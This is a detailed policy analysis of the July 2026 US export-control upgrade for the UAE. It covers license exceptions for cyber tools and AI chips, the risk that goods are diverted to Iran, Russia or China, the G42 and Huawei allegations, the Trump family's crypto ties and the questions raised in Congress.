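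The UAE has in any case promised not to build such a plant. In its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which took effect in December 2009, it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. US law generally requires such an agreement before companies can export reactors or fuel. Since 2015, the Energy Department has also let Americans share most ordinary reactor technology with the UAE without a specific authorization.

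ENEC's access to the most important American nuclear goods and know-how therefore depends on the 2009 agreement and the other two agencies' rules. The upgrade would help ENEC get valves, sensors and similar equipment if BIS approved the company for STA.

### Chip packaging

BIS mentioned semiconductor packaging in the body of its Federal Register notice, but not in the summary or the press release. In packaging, a manufacturer mounts finished chips on a base, connects them and seals them. This has become more difficult because manufacturers now combine several chips, such as processors and memory, in a single package.

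The notice does not name any controlled packaging equipment. One plausible example is the pressure sensors in the vacuum chambers where manufacturers deposit thin layers of metal to connect chips. BIS controls pressure sensors under 2B230 if the parts exposed to the gas are made of certain materials, including aluminum and nickel-rich alloys, and the sensors are accurate to better than one percent of full scale. Enrichment plants use such sensors to monitor uranium hexafluoride. Another example is equipment that measures distances to within 0.2 micrometers without touching the object. BIS controls this equipment for national security reasons.

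Exporters can use STA for both kinds of equipment, but it is hard to see who in the UAE would receive it for packaging chips. G42 and Core42 have approval only for AI chips and related items. Apple, Google and Amazon have approval for STA and design their own chips, but they pay other companies to package them. If one of those contractors opened a plant in Abu Dhabi, it would be the end user and could not rely on its customer's approval.

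BIS may have been thinking of future projects. Until it approves a company that packages chips in the UAE, a supplier will usually need a license for this equipment.

### Surveillance tools for the government

License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE) covers two sensitive kinds of technology. The first is systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how the computer works. Security companies use these systems to test their clients' networks, and spies use them to break into networks. The second is network surveillance systems, which can search a whole telecom network's internet traffic for a particular person.

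BIS created License Exception ACE in 2021 so that new controls on cyber tools would not obstruct ordinary security work, but it kept a license requirement for most sales to governments it trusted less. Section 740.22(c)(2) of the EAR bars exporters from using ACE for a "government end user" in any Group D country, apart from some narrow cases involving countries that are also in A:6.

The UAE was in Group D only because of chemical, biological and missile concerns, which are unrelated to hacking. When BIS removed it in July, the ACE restriction on its government also ended. Squire Patton Boggs inferred this from the amended country table and noted that BIS had not highlighted it. In its notice, BIS said only that "additional provisions" of ACE would be available. Covington read the change much the same way.

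eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* shows section 740.22 as it stood on August 6, 2026, four weeks after the upgrade. The section's restriction still depends on membership of Group D, with no special provision for the UAE. A buyer does not need to be on the approved list to receive cyber tools under ACE.

ACE also defines the government much more broadly than the approved list does. Its definition includes national, regional and local bodies, so it clearly covers Dubai Police, whose position under STA is uncertain. It also includes utilities, telecom companies, airlines, ports and arms makers if a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board.

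State-owned companies therefore benefit from this change even though they can't use STA. The telecom company e&, formerly Etisalat, is majority-owned by a federal investment fund. Before July, American suppliers could not use ACE to sell it a network surveillance system, but now they apparently can.

Private Emirati companies were already eligible, because ACE restricts private buyers only in countries in D:1 and D:5. Banks and hospitals were also eligible, including state-owned ones. But a private contractor acting for the government counted as part of the government, so an Emirati agency could not avoid the old restriction by ordering through a contractor.

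### What ACE still rules out

The most important remaining limit is that an exporter can't use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to compromise information or a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The text makes no exception for police with a warrant. An American company would need a license if Dubai Police said they wanted the tool to break into suspects' phones, but it could use ACE if they wanted to test the security of their own network.

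The limit may be weaker for network surveillance. A telecom company is the operator of its own network, so it could arguably give permission to monitor its customers' traffic. The text is unclear on whether the customers must also give permission, so a cautious exporter would ask BIS.

Encryption creates a further obstacle. BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) address penetration testing software that could fall under both the cyber and the encryption entries. Exporters of such software must also comply with the encryption controls, which have their own exception, ENC, that the July rule did not amend. Separate controls cover devices mainly useful for secretly intercepting communications, and the end-user restrictions in Part 744 still apply.

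A sale that passes these tests faces little further oversight. The supplier does not need the signed statement that STA requires from private recipients, and Akin Gump's *Comparison of Encryption and Category 4 Controls and License Exceptions* notes that ACE requires no reporting. If the sale had needed a license application, officials could have considered how the agency treats dissidents before the tool left the United States, but under ACE the seller makes that judgment.

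### The UAE's record

The exporter's "reason to know" matters because of past allegations against the UAE. In 2016 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had tried to infect the iPhone of the Emirati human rights activist Ahmed Mansoor with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It considered the UAE government the likely operator. Emirati authorities arrested Mansoor the following year, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison over social media posts.

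Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence staff had helped the UAE hack activists, journalists and foreign officials in an operation called Project Raven. Three of the Americans agreed in 2021 to pay more than $1.6 million to resolve US criminal charges, which included providing defense services without the State Department's permission.

Anwar Gargash, then minister of state for foreign affairs, acknowledged in response to the Project Raven report that the UAE had a "cyber capability" but denied that it targeted Americans or friendly countries. In 2021 the foreign ministry said reports that the UAE had used spyware against journalists and others were false and without evidence.

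Neither case depended on an exception like ACE. Pegasus came from Israel, and the Project Raven charges were based partly on the ITAR, which the July rule did not change. But an American company that receives an order for intrusion tools from an Emirati security agency would struggle to argue that it had no reason to ask how they would be used.

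## Why did Washington do it, and how was the decision made?

BIS presented the July upgrade as recognition for a military partner that had helped the United States in its war on Iran. Press reports also described years of Emirati lobbying, a stalled chip deal and warnings from Commerce Department staff. Democrats in Congress also point to a January 2025 deal in which investors backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

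Much of this is on the public record, but some comes from unnamed sources. The claim that the money influenced the rule is an inference, mainly from the order of events.

| Date | Event | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The United States names the UAE a Major Defense Partner | Official announcement |
| January 2025 | Tahnoon-backed investors agree to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial | Press report a year later; the company then defended the deal |
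| May 2025 | The two governments agree on a framework for AI cooperation | Official statement |
| November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves chips for G42 | Official statement |
| February to April 2026 | The UAE bombs targets in Iran | Press report citing unnamed people |
| After the war began | Emirati officials ask the White House for better treatment | Press report |
| March 26, 2026 | The working group on the AI framework meets for the first time | Official statement |
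| Before July 10, 2026 | Commerce staff warn about security risks | Press report |
| July 10, 2026 | BIS upgrades the UAE | Official rule |

### The official reasons

In the first sentence of its press release, BIS cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, which only India shares, and the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the US war on Iran that began in February 2026. In the Federal Register notice, BIS added that the US and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and the armed groups it supports, including Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. BIS credited the UAE with a "key role" in the operation but did not describe that role.

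BIS also cited trade and investment. It valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, a figure that seems to include money the UAE has only promised. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership* (2026) describes a commitment to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) also treats the $1 trillion as a pledge.

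For AI chips, BIS relied on the May 2025 framework. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the two governments planned a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi as part of a five-gigawatt cluster. They also agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States. According to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, the UAE promised to match its investments in American AI infrastructure in the region with equivalent ones in the United States. BIS reported in July that the UAE had reaffirmed this promise, but gave no amount or deadline.

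The framework explains little of the rule beyond the chip provisions. The Commerce Department's statement on the framework does not mention drones, satellites or military equipment, and BIS tied only the chip provisions to the framework. BIS justified the provisions on other technology by citing the military and commercial partnership and the UAE's own export controls.

BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods and noted that an American export control officer works there. But it did not name a new Emirati law or a completed review to explain why the UAE no longer belonged on the lists for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons. It also did not explain why it had originally put the UAE on those lists.

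### The UAE's part in the war

The UAE may have done far more in the war than BIS acknowledged. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the UAE struck dozens of targets inside Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel. According to Ynet's summary of the report, the strikes began near the start of the war and ended the day after a ceasefire was announced in April. The targets reportedly included the port city of Bandar Abbas, an oil refinery on Lavan Island and, together with Israel, a petrochemical complex at Asaluyeh.

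Iran fired more than 2,800 missiles and drones at the UAE during the same period, more than at any other country. Some of the Emirati strikes were reportedly retaliation for attacks on the UAE's own oil and gas facilities. In response to the Journal's report, the UAE's Foreign Ministry neither confirmed nor denied the strikes, but said that Iran bore full responsibility for the attacks and their consequences.

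Other Gulf states were more cautious. Saudi Arabia reportedly complained to Washington that the Emirati strikes were making attacks on the region's energy facilities more likely, and wanted the United States to press the UAE to stop. This difference may help explain why the UAE got the upgrade and its neighbors did not. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) cites a July 14 Journal report that the administration was rewarding the UAE for its help by expanding its access to chips. Leber and colleagues also thought officials probably wanted to reward a close and vocal supporter.

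But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's partnership on Iran did not necessarily show that it could keep a data center secure. The same objection applies to export controls on thermal cameras and aircraft parts, since a country's air force can fight well alongside the United States while its traders ship American goods to Iran or China.

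### A stalled chip deal

The UAE wanted easier access to American technology long before the war. According to Semafor, the country had lobbied for the change for years, but earlier administrations feared the most closely guarded technologies could leak to China.

The lobbying continued under Trump. Tahnoon visited the White House on March 18, 2025. The following month, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) warned the administration to be wary of the UAE courting it for more chips. In May, Trump visited the Gulf and the two governments announced the framework. It reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going directly to G42, which Tahnoon chairs.

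Each sale still needed a license, and some American officials hesitated. They worried that China could gain access to the technology and were weighing whether to sell directly to Tahnoon's company, Middle East Eye wrote, citing the Wall Street Journal. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of what the company had hoped to receive each year. The first chips arrived in May 2026, a year after the framework, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

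The working group meant to oversee the framework was slow too. The governments had promised to establish it within 30 days, but it first met on March 26, 2026, ten months later. By then the war had begun. Three days before the meeting, Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said current events made the group's work "even more meaningful", The National (2026) reported. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, attended the meeting and said Congress highly valued the partnership.

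After the meeting, the State Department said the two countries would "deepen technical exchanges" on export controls and investment screening. It promised the UAE continued access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). At the time, the Commerce Department could still attach security conditions to each license. In July, BIS removed the license requirement for approved recipients, so it could no longer set new conditions when licensing exports to them.

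The rule also settled an argument inside the administration. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reports a former Commerce official saying that there would no longer be room for debate over licenses for companies such as G42. A license system lets officials who have doubts object to each sale, and STA removes that opportunity for other technology.

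### Asking for India's treatment

After the war began, Tahnoon and other Emirati officials took the request that preceded the rule directly to the White House and cited India as an example, according to a Jerusalem Post summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. India became a major defense partner in 2016 and entered A:5 two years later.

BIS put the same argument first in its press release, that the UAE is a Major Defense Partner. This suggests that the lobbying may have worked, but the argument was an obvious one for anyone making the UAE's case. The status alone can't explain the timing, because the UAE had held it for 22 months when BIS acted.

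Emirati officials and companies had plenty of other contact with the administration. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Executive Affairs Authority, led a delegation that met Vice President JD Vance and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to discuss the AI partnership, according to GCC Business News' *UAE and US review expansion of economic and tech partnership*. On June 1, 2026, executives from Core42 and MGX spoke at a private dinner in Washington where Helberg gave a briefing. BIS named both companies in its notice less than six weeks later. Such meetings are normal in Washington, and the business council that hosted the dinner reported no discussion of the UAE's country group.

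The Journal reported that Emirati officials also indicated G42 would become an American company with mostly American owners. Beyond that, Leber and colleagues saw no new security commitments to the United States and no visible concessions on the UAE's relationships with China or Russia.

The UAE presented the upgrade as already earned. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (2026) said that the UAE had proved to be one of the most steadfast US allies under six presidents.

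### Warnings from Commerce staff

Politico reported in July 2026 that staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House went ahead anyway. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, summarized the report in an August 5 letter to Lutnick (Warren 2026). She wrote that Commerce Department staff had warned that the technology could reach China, and that the administration had overruled career officials' recommendations.

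If that is right, it shows that officials disagreed, but not that anyone broke the law. Political appointees can overrule civil servants, and they may have given the alliance against Iran more weight than an export control analyst would. Still, a warning of this kind deserves an answer, and BIS did not publish one. Its notice discusses the risk of diversion in one sentence, which describes the bureau's work with Emirati authorities to stop illicit buyers.

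Outsiders have little else to examine because of how BIS made the rule. BIS did not have to propose the rule first, so it had no public comments to answer. It also described the rule as "not significant" under Executive Order 12866. Under that order, the White House budget office normally reviews significant rules and gives other departments a chance to comment.

Representatives Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, both Democrats, called the upgrade "one of the most consequential changes" to a country's export status in recent years. The two descriptions do not quite contradict each other, because the executive order's test depends partly on a rule's economic effect, and BIS expected this rule to save exporters only $950 in paperwork. However, a rule can also be significant under the order because it raises a new policy issue. BIS had just admitted the UAE to A:5, and Freifeld noted that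 it is the only member that belongs to none of the four export control regimes.

BIS did not say in the notice whether the State, Defense and Energy Departments had agreed. The label doesn't prove that BIS bypassed them, since officials can consult each other without a formal review.

### The stake in World Liberty Financial

Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's Middle East envoy, and two of Witkoff's sons. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, Aryam Investment 1, a firm associated with Tahnoon, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The Trump family's businesses reportedly received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoff family at least $31 million, according to *American National Security FOR SALE*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats that relies mainly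 on press coverage.

The public learned of the stake only in January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. The company did not dispute making the deal. Its spokesman, David Wachsman, said the company believed the investment was best for its growth and called any connection with the administration's chip decisions "100% false", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm*.

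The deal also created ties between World Liberty and G42. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, and Martin Edelman, its general counsel, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while still working for G42.

World Liberty can also profit from MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance, which World Liberty announced in May 2025. MGX paid Binance, not the Trump family, but it paid in USD1, whose issuer can earn interest on the dollars backing the coins for as long as someone holds them. The staff report quotes a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent return on the $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million.

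In July, Warren said that Trump had made $263 million related to the sale of the stake (Senate Banking Committee, *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips*, 2026). She did not explain how this figure relates to the $187 million, which is for the family's businesses.

The White House denied in early 2026 that the investment had anything to do with chip sales to the UAE. Spokeswoman Anna Kelly said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. White House counsel David Warrington said that the president was not involved in business deals that would implicate his constitutional responsibilities, and that Witkoff complied with ethics rules. The Jerusalem Post reported that the White House again denied any conflict after the July rule.

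The trust may keep Trump out of the company's management, but he still has a financial interest in it. His disclosure forms from 2025 list $57.3 million in income from token sales. In November, IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026) reported that when *60 Minutes* asked Trump whether foreign investors were buying influence through the company, he said he did not know. Later that month, IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) described renewed scrutiny of the investment's timing.

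### How much the timing proves

The Democratic staff report lists ten decisions that benefited the UAE after the investment, including a $1.4 billion arms sale, Trump's pardon of Binance's founder and several steps on AI chips. It says these decisions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

Some of the ten are weak evidence for that. When the administration scrapped President Biden's system of chip quotas in May 2025, it lifted limits on many other countries too. And according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 was approved in November 2025 for the same number of chips as Humain, a Saudi rival, so Tahnoon's stake had evidently not won G42 a larger allowance.

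The July rule fits the suspicion better because it favored the UAE alone. It also benefited G42 and MGX, which Tahnoon controls. But BIS issued it almost 18 months after the investment and only about five months after the start of the war, during which the UAE had given Washington a separate reason to be grateful.

The case is even weaker for technology other than chips. Neither G42 nor MGX can receive anything under STA. The main Emirati beneficiaries are government agencies, above all the armed forces, as one would expect if the upgrade were a reward for military help. Tahnoon is a senior member of the Emirati government, so the rule may still have helped him politically.

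The conflict of interest exists whether or not the money changed any decision. The president's family received a large sum from an investor, and the president's administration later made a decision that benefited the investor's companies and government. Internal records could show whether the investment influenced the upgrade, for example by revealing who first proposed it and how officials answered the staff's objections.

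### Questions from Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary of commerce who heads BIS, testified about the bureau's budget before the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) did not mention the UAE, but told the committee that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin". That is a problem for the rule, which relies less on reviewing sales beforehand and more on catching violations afterward.

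Kamlager-Dove asked whether Kessler or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with representatives of World Liberty Financial or members of Trump's family. Kessler said he had not but did not say whether Lutnick had, according to *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests* (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Even if true, his answer leaves open whether someone above him had such a conversation. Kamlager-Dove said the same day that the arrangement could be "an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

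Senator Warren asked Lutnick seven questions in a letter dated August 5. She requested copies of any risk analysis the Commerce Department had done before the upgrade, including analysis of the risk that goods would pass through the UAE to China or Iran. She also asked whether other departments had raised concerns, and whether BIS planned to admit more countries to A:5 that belong to none of the export control regimes.

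Parts of the letter overstate what the rule did. Warren wrote that G42 would get license-free access to AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology", but G42's approval covers only the chips and related items. She also described STA as requiring no end-use documentation, but private recipients have to sign a statement.

Kamlager-Dove and Meeks followed on August 19 with a letter that asked Lutnick six questions and set a deadline of September 2 (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). They asked him about conversations with World Liberty or the Trump family, whether the president or White House staff had requested the upgrade, and whether the State, Energy and Defense Departments had approved it. On the official justification, they asked what had changed in the UAE's conduct and whether the two governments had any written agreement on export controls or diversion.

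They too made a mistake, writing that countries in D:3 and D:4 are subject to US arms embargoes. The embargoed countries are in D:5, and the UAE was never in that group. The error makes the upgrade look larger than it was, but it does not affect the questions.

Democrats had been asking about the UAE's ties to the Trump family since before the rule:

- In September 2025, Warren and Senator Elissa Slotkin called for an investigation of Witkoff and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. The State Department's internal watchdog replied in December without committing to one, according to Middle East Eye.
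- House Oversight Democrats requested a review of whether Tahnoon's stake had influenced the chip licenses and whether the White House had made the decision.
- In April 2026, Representative Jamie Raskin introduced a resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that concerned turning over any payments from the UAE to the Treasury. The House sent it to a committee.
- In June, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee called for hearings at which officials would explain "under oath what they knew and when" about payments to the two families.

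All of these were requests. As members of the minority in both houses, Democrats could not schedule hearings or issue subpoenas without Republican support.

### When Democrats take over

Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Export controls fall mainly to the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where Warren and Meeks are the senior Democrats and would normally become chairs. On the day of the upgrade, Warren demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify. Either committee could then summon them and subpoena the memoranda, intelligence assessments and records of dissent that Meeks and Kamlager-Dove requested. The administration could still fight a subpoena, especially one for records of White House discussions, so the documents might take months or years to come out.

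Reversing the upgrade by law would be harder, because Trump could veto a bill and Congress would then need two-thirds majorities in both houses to override him. The bills that Warren's office highlighted in July have some Republican support, including from Senators Tom Cotton and Jim Banks, but they deal with AI chips. As her office described them, they would not stop the Emirati armed forces from receiving aircraft parts under STA.

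Warren, as chair of the Banking Committee, could also put pressure on the president's business interests by holding up crypto legislation. Trump's family and the rest of the crypto industry have a stake in how Congress regulates digital currencies, and Warren said in July that Congress should pass no crypto legislation unless it stops the president and his family from profiting from crypto.

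## Can the UAE keep the technology from being diverted?

Emirati trading companies have repeatedly passed American goods on to Iran and Russia, and the approved list stops them from buying under STA. The list offers less protection when an approved recipient passes goods on. The most serious recent allegations concern two recipients that BIS has approved. Sudan's government and others accuse the UAE of arming a paramilitary force in Sudan, and G42 reportedly gave technology to the Chinese company Huawei. The UAE and G42 deny these allegations.

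### How diversion works

The UAE imports far more than it uses and ships much of the rest to Iran, Africa and Central Asia. Most of this trade is legal, but it makes an order from Dubai look normal wherever the goods are really going.

Suppose an Iranian drone maker wants American motion sensors that it can't buy directly. To hide the real buyer, a partner registers a trading company in one of Dubai's free zones, where foreigners can own a business outright and goods can pass through without customs duty. The company orders the sensors from an American distributor and names a local survey firm as the end user. The distributor finds neither name on a US government blacklist and ships the sensors. A freight company in the free zone repacks them and sends them across the Gulf. If BIS later blacklists the trading company, the partner can register another.

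Many real cases have followed this pattern:

- **Iran, 2006 to 2008.** BIS restricted all exports to Mayrow General Trading, a Dubai company, and its associates in June 2006 because it had information that they were buying electronics usable in roadside bombs. In September 2008, the Justice Department announced charges against 16 foreign people and companies over shipments to Iran through Dubai and other places.
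- **Syria, 2013.** Computerlinks FZCO, a distributor in a Dubai free zone, agreed to pay BIS $2.8 million over American equipment for monitoring internet traffic that ended up in Syria. It had told the manufacturer that the buyers were Iraq's telecommunications ministry and an Afghan internet provider.
- **Iran, 2023.** Kambiz Attar Kashani, an American and Iranian citizen, used two front companies in the UAE to buy American electronics and software for customers that included Iran's central bank. A federal court in New York imposed a sentence of 30 months in prison.
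- **Russia, 2025.** Nikolay Goltsev, who lived in Montreal, received 40 months for sending American electronics to Russia through companies in several places, including Turkey, Hong Kong and the UAE. Ukraine had found some of the same kinds of parts in captured Russian weapons.

The United States keeps adding entities in the UAE to its export blacklist. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) added 32 entities, including two in the UAE. The most serious public allegation involving China concerns G42, and no court has tested it.

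These court cases show that private traders and distributors are usually the ones who divert goods, and BIS has not approved any Emirati company of that kind for STA. The cases can't show how common diversion is, because nobody counts undetected shipments.

The other exceptions that the July rule widened are more vulnerable to diversion because they do not depend on the approved list. For example, the yearly LVS limit on corrosion-resistant valves and pumps applies to each customer, so it does less to stop someone who controls several front companies. An exporter who knows about the scheme would be breaking the law, but front companies are meant to hide it from the exporter.

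### Weapons in Sudan

The approved list can't prevent diversion by the UAE government itself. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, have been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023. In January 2024, a United Nations panel of experts said allegations that the UAE was supplying the RSF with weapons through an airport in eastern Chad were credible. A year later, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, said a Biden administration briefing had made clear that the UAE was arming the RSF despite its assurances to Washington.

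Amnesty International found evidence that weapons from other countries had taken the same route. In November 2024, it identified Emirati-made armored vehicles in Sudan that carried a French system for launching smoke and decoys. In May 2025, it reported that Chinese guided bombs and howitzers in Sudan had almost certainly come through the UAE.

The UAE denies arming either side. It said its flights to Chad carried humanitarian aid, and it called Amnesty's 2025 findings baseless. Sudan accused the UAE before the International Court of Justice of complicity in genocide, but the court dismissed the case in May 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the facts.

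Amnesty's findings concerned French and Chinese equipment, not American goods exported under a BIS license. But the French system resembles the smoke equipment and decoys that the Emirati armed forces can now order from the United States under STA.

American law would forbid the same transfer if the parts were American. The transfer would break the "complete the chain" condition on military goods shipped under STA. Sudan is also under a US arms embargo, so a foreign-made vehicle with even one American 600 series part generally needs a BIS license to go there.

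The UAE's upgrade did not lift an embargo, because embargoed countries belong to D:5. The August letter from the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove incorrectly placed them in D:3 and D:4. D:5 includes Sudan, Iran, Russia and China, where critics fear the goods will go.

Detecting diversion is the harder problem, because the UAE's armed forces do not have to agree in advance to American end-use checks. Amnesty identified the French equipment from photos and videos posted online. A landing gear door or a thermal camera would be much harder to spot that way.

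If the allegations are true, BIS has given its broadest approval to a government that broke its word about weapons. BIS did not mention Sudan in its Federal Register notice. Washington can still put strong pressure on the UAE, because the State Department still decides whether to license the fighter jets and missiles the UAE wants most.

### G42, Huawei and the missiles

In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 had transferred technology to Huawei, and that China then used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials reportedly believed the improvement would give Chinese pilots more time to fire at American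 fighters in a war over Taiwan.

G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), an article in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. The newspaper also reported that the Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List but never did.

The public evidence is thin. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the software. In *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favors a hard line on China, described the report as unconfirmed but still urged the administration to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE while intelligence agencies investigated further.

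It is also unclear whether the software was American. If G42 developed it without controlled American content, US export rules might not have applied, which would fit Middle East Eye's observation that the UAE may not have broken any laws. The episode would then not be an example of diversion, but it would still be evidence about the company's judgment in 2022, when it worked closely with Huawei.

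In 2024, G42 began to remove Chinese hardware from its data centers and sell its Chinese investments, Il Foglio reported. One of its funds had owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the same year. According to FDD, the Biden administration held up that investment until G42 made several concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment from its networks.

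G42 also has a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, which combines physical security, cybersecurity and customer screening at the sites where the company keeps controlled American chips. These are the right controls, but outsiders have to rely largely on G42's own description of the system.

Critics are not convinced. In the August 5 letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Warren quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the United States had intercepted communications about China's plans for G42. China reportedly aimed to use the relationship "to steal American technology and AI algorithms". The report is evidence of China's intentions and does not show what G42 did. But a company can leak technology unintentionally, and China would have reason to keep trying after the Huawei equipment was gone.

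For technology other than chips, G42's record matters less for now because the company can't receive anything under STA. It would become important if G42 applied for approval to do so, since BIS said it would consider each applicant's track record.

### Computers that never leave the country

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Abu Dhabi over the internet doesn't need to smuggle it out. Until November 2026, American export controls did not generally prevent such rentals. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

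BIS could still forbid such rentals in the conditions of an individual chip license. Leber and colleagues therefore objected in July that, by removing the licenses, the upgrade had also removed the limits on Chinese remote access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, warned that the UAE would become "a back door for China".

The November rule addresses much of that objection. Its license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022, whereas G42's November 2025 approval was for up to 35,000 newer, faster chips.

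When data centers are linked to share work, the limit applies to the group as a whole, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. BIS also requires operators to investigate whether companies from the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control their customers.

The rule leaves two gaps. A Chinese company can rent computing power below the limit without a license, and a larger customer can hide behind a front company, much as the Iranian drone maker did. The second gap may be harder to close for computing than for goods, because customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

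### The UAE's own controls

The UAE built its export control system after an embarrassing case of nuclear smuggling. In October 2003, Western governments stopped the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya's secret nuclear program. The parts had come through Dubai, which the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan used as a hub for selling nuclear technology.

BIS then put pressure on the UAE by proposing, in February 2007, a new country group for "destinations of diversion concern". The proposal did not name any countries, but many people expected the group to include the UAE. The UAE passed a law on controlled imports and exports later that year, and BIS never created the group.

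A 2021 law on goods subject to non-proliferation controls replaced an earlier one. The UAE's Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation now issues permits for controlled goods. The controls cover the free zones and goods that only pass through the country.

Another sign of progress came in February 2024, when the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, took the UAE off its list of countries under closer monitoring. The war has also given the UAE a strong reason to stop Iranian buyers, since an American sensor diverted through Dubai could end up in a drone aimed at Abu Dhabi. It has no comparable reason to stop goods going to Russia or China, with which it has good relations.

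BIS praised the UAE's export controls in July but published no figures on how many shipments the UAE had seized, permits it had refused or traders it had prosecuted. Without those figures, it is hard to tell how well the UAE enforces its controls.

Members of the four multilateral export control regimes tell one another when they refuse an export, so that a buyer refused in Germany can't simply try Japan. The UAE belongs to none of the four and does not receive these notices as a member would. The United States can share some of the same information with the UAE directly, but it can't freely pass on what other members tell it in confidence.

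Membership is no guarantee either, as Russia's case shows, and the UAE could in principle enforce similar controls without being a member. The critics' stronger argument is that the United States gave up some leverage. In 2007 the threat of a worse status seems to have helped produce an Emirati law, but in 2026 BIS granted a better status without publishing any new Emirati commitment on export controls. BIS can still threaten to take that status away.

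### What a license adds

For approved recipients, STA replaces most of the checks that take place before a shipment and keeps many of those that come afterward.

| Check | Individual license | STA in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Officials review the sale before shipment | Yes | No, BIS approves the recipient once |
| Officials can set conditions for that sale | Yes | No, only the standard conditions apply |
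| An American officer can visit the buyer before approval | Yes | Not for each sale |
| The exporter reports the shipment to the government | Yes | Yes |
| American officials can ask to inspect the goods later | Yes | Yes, but only private recipients of military and space items must agree in advance |
| Part 744 limits on users and uses | Yes | Yes |

Defenders of the upgrade emphasize the checks that remain. Morgan Lewis cautioned that STA "is not a blanket authorization", because the exporter must still confirm that the item, the users, the use and the structure of the deal all qualify. Arnold & Porter went further and said the rule recognizes the UAE as a "trusted node" in the supply chain for American technology.

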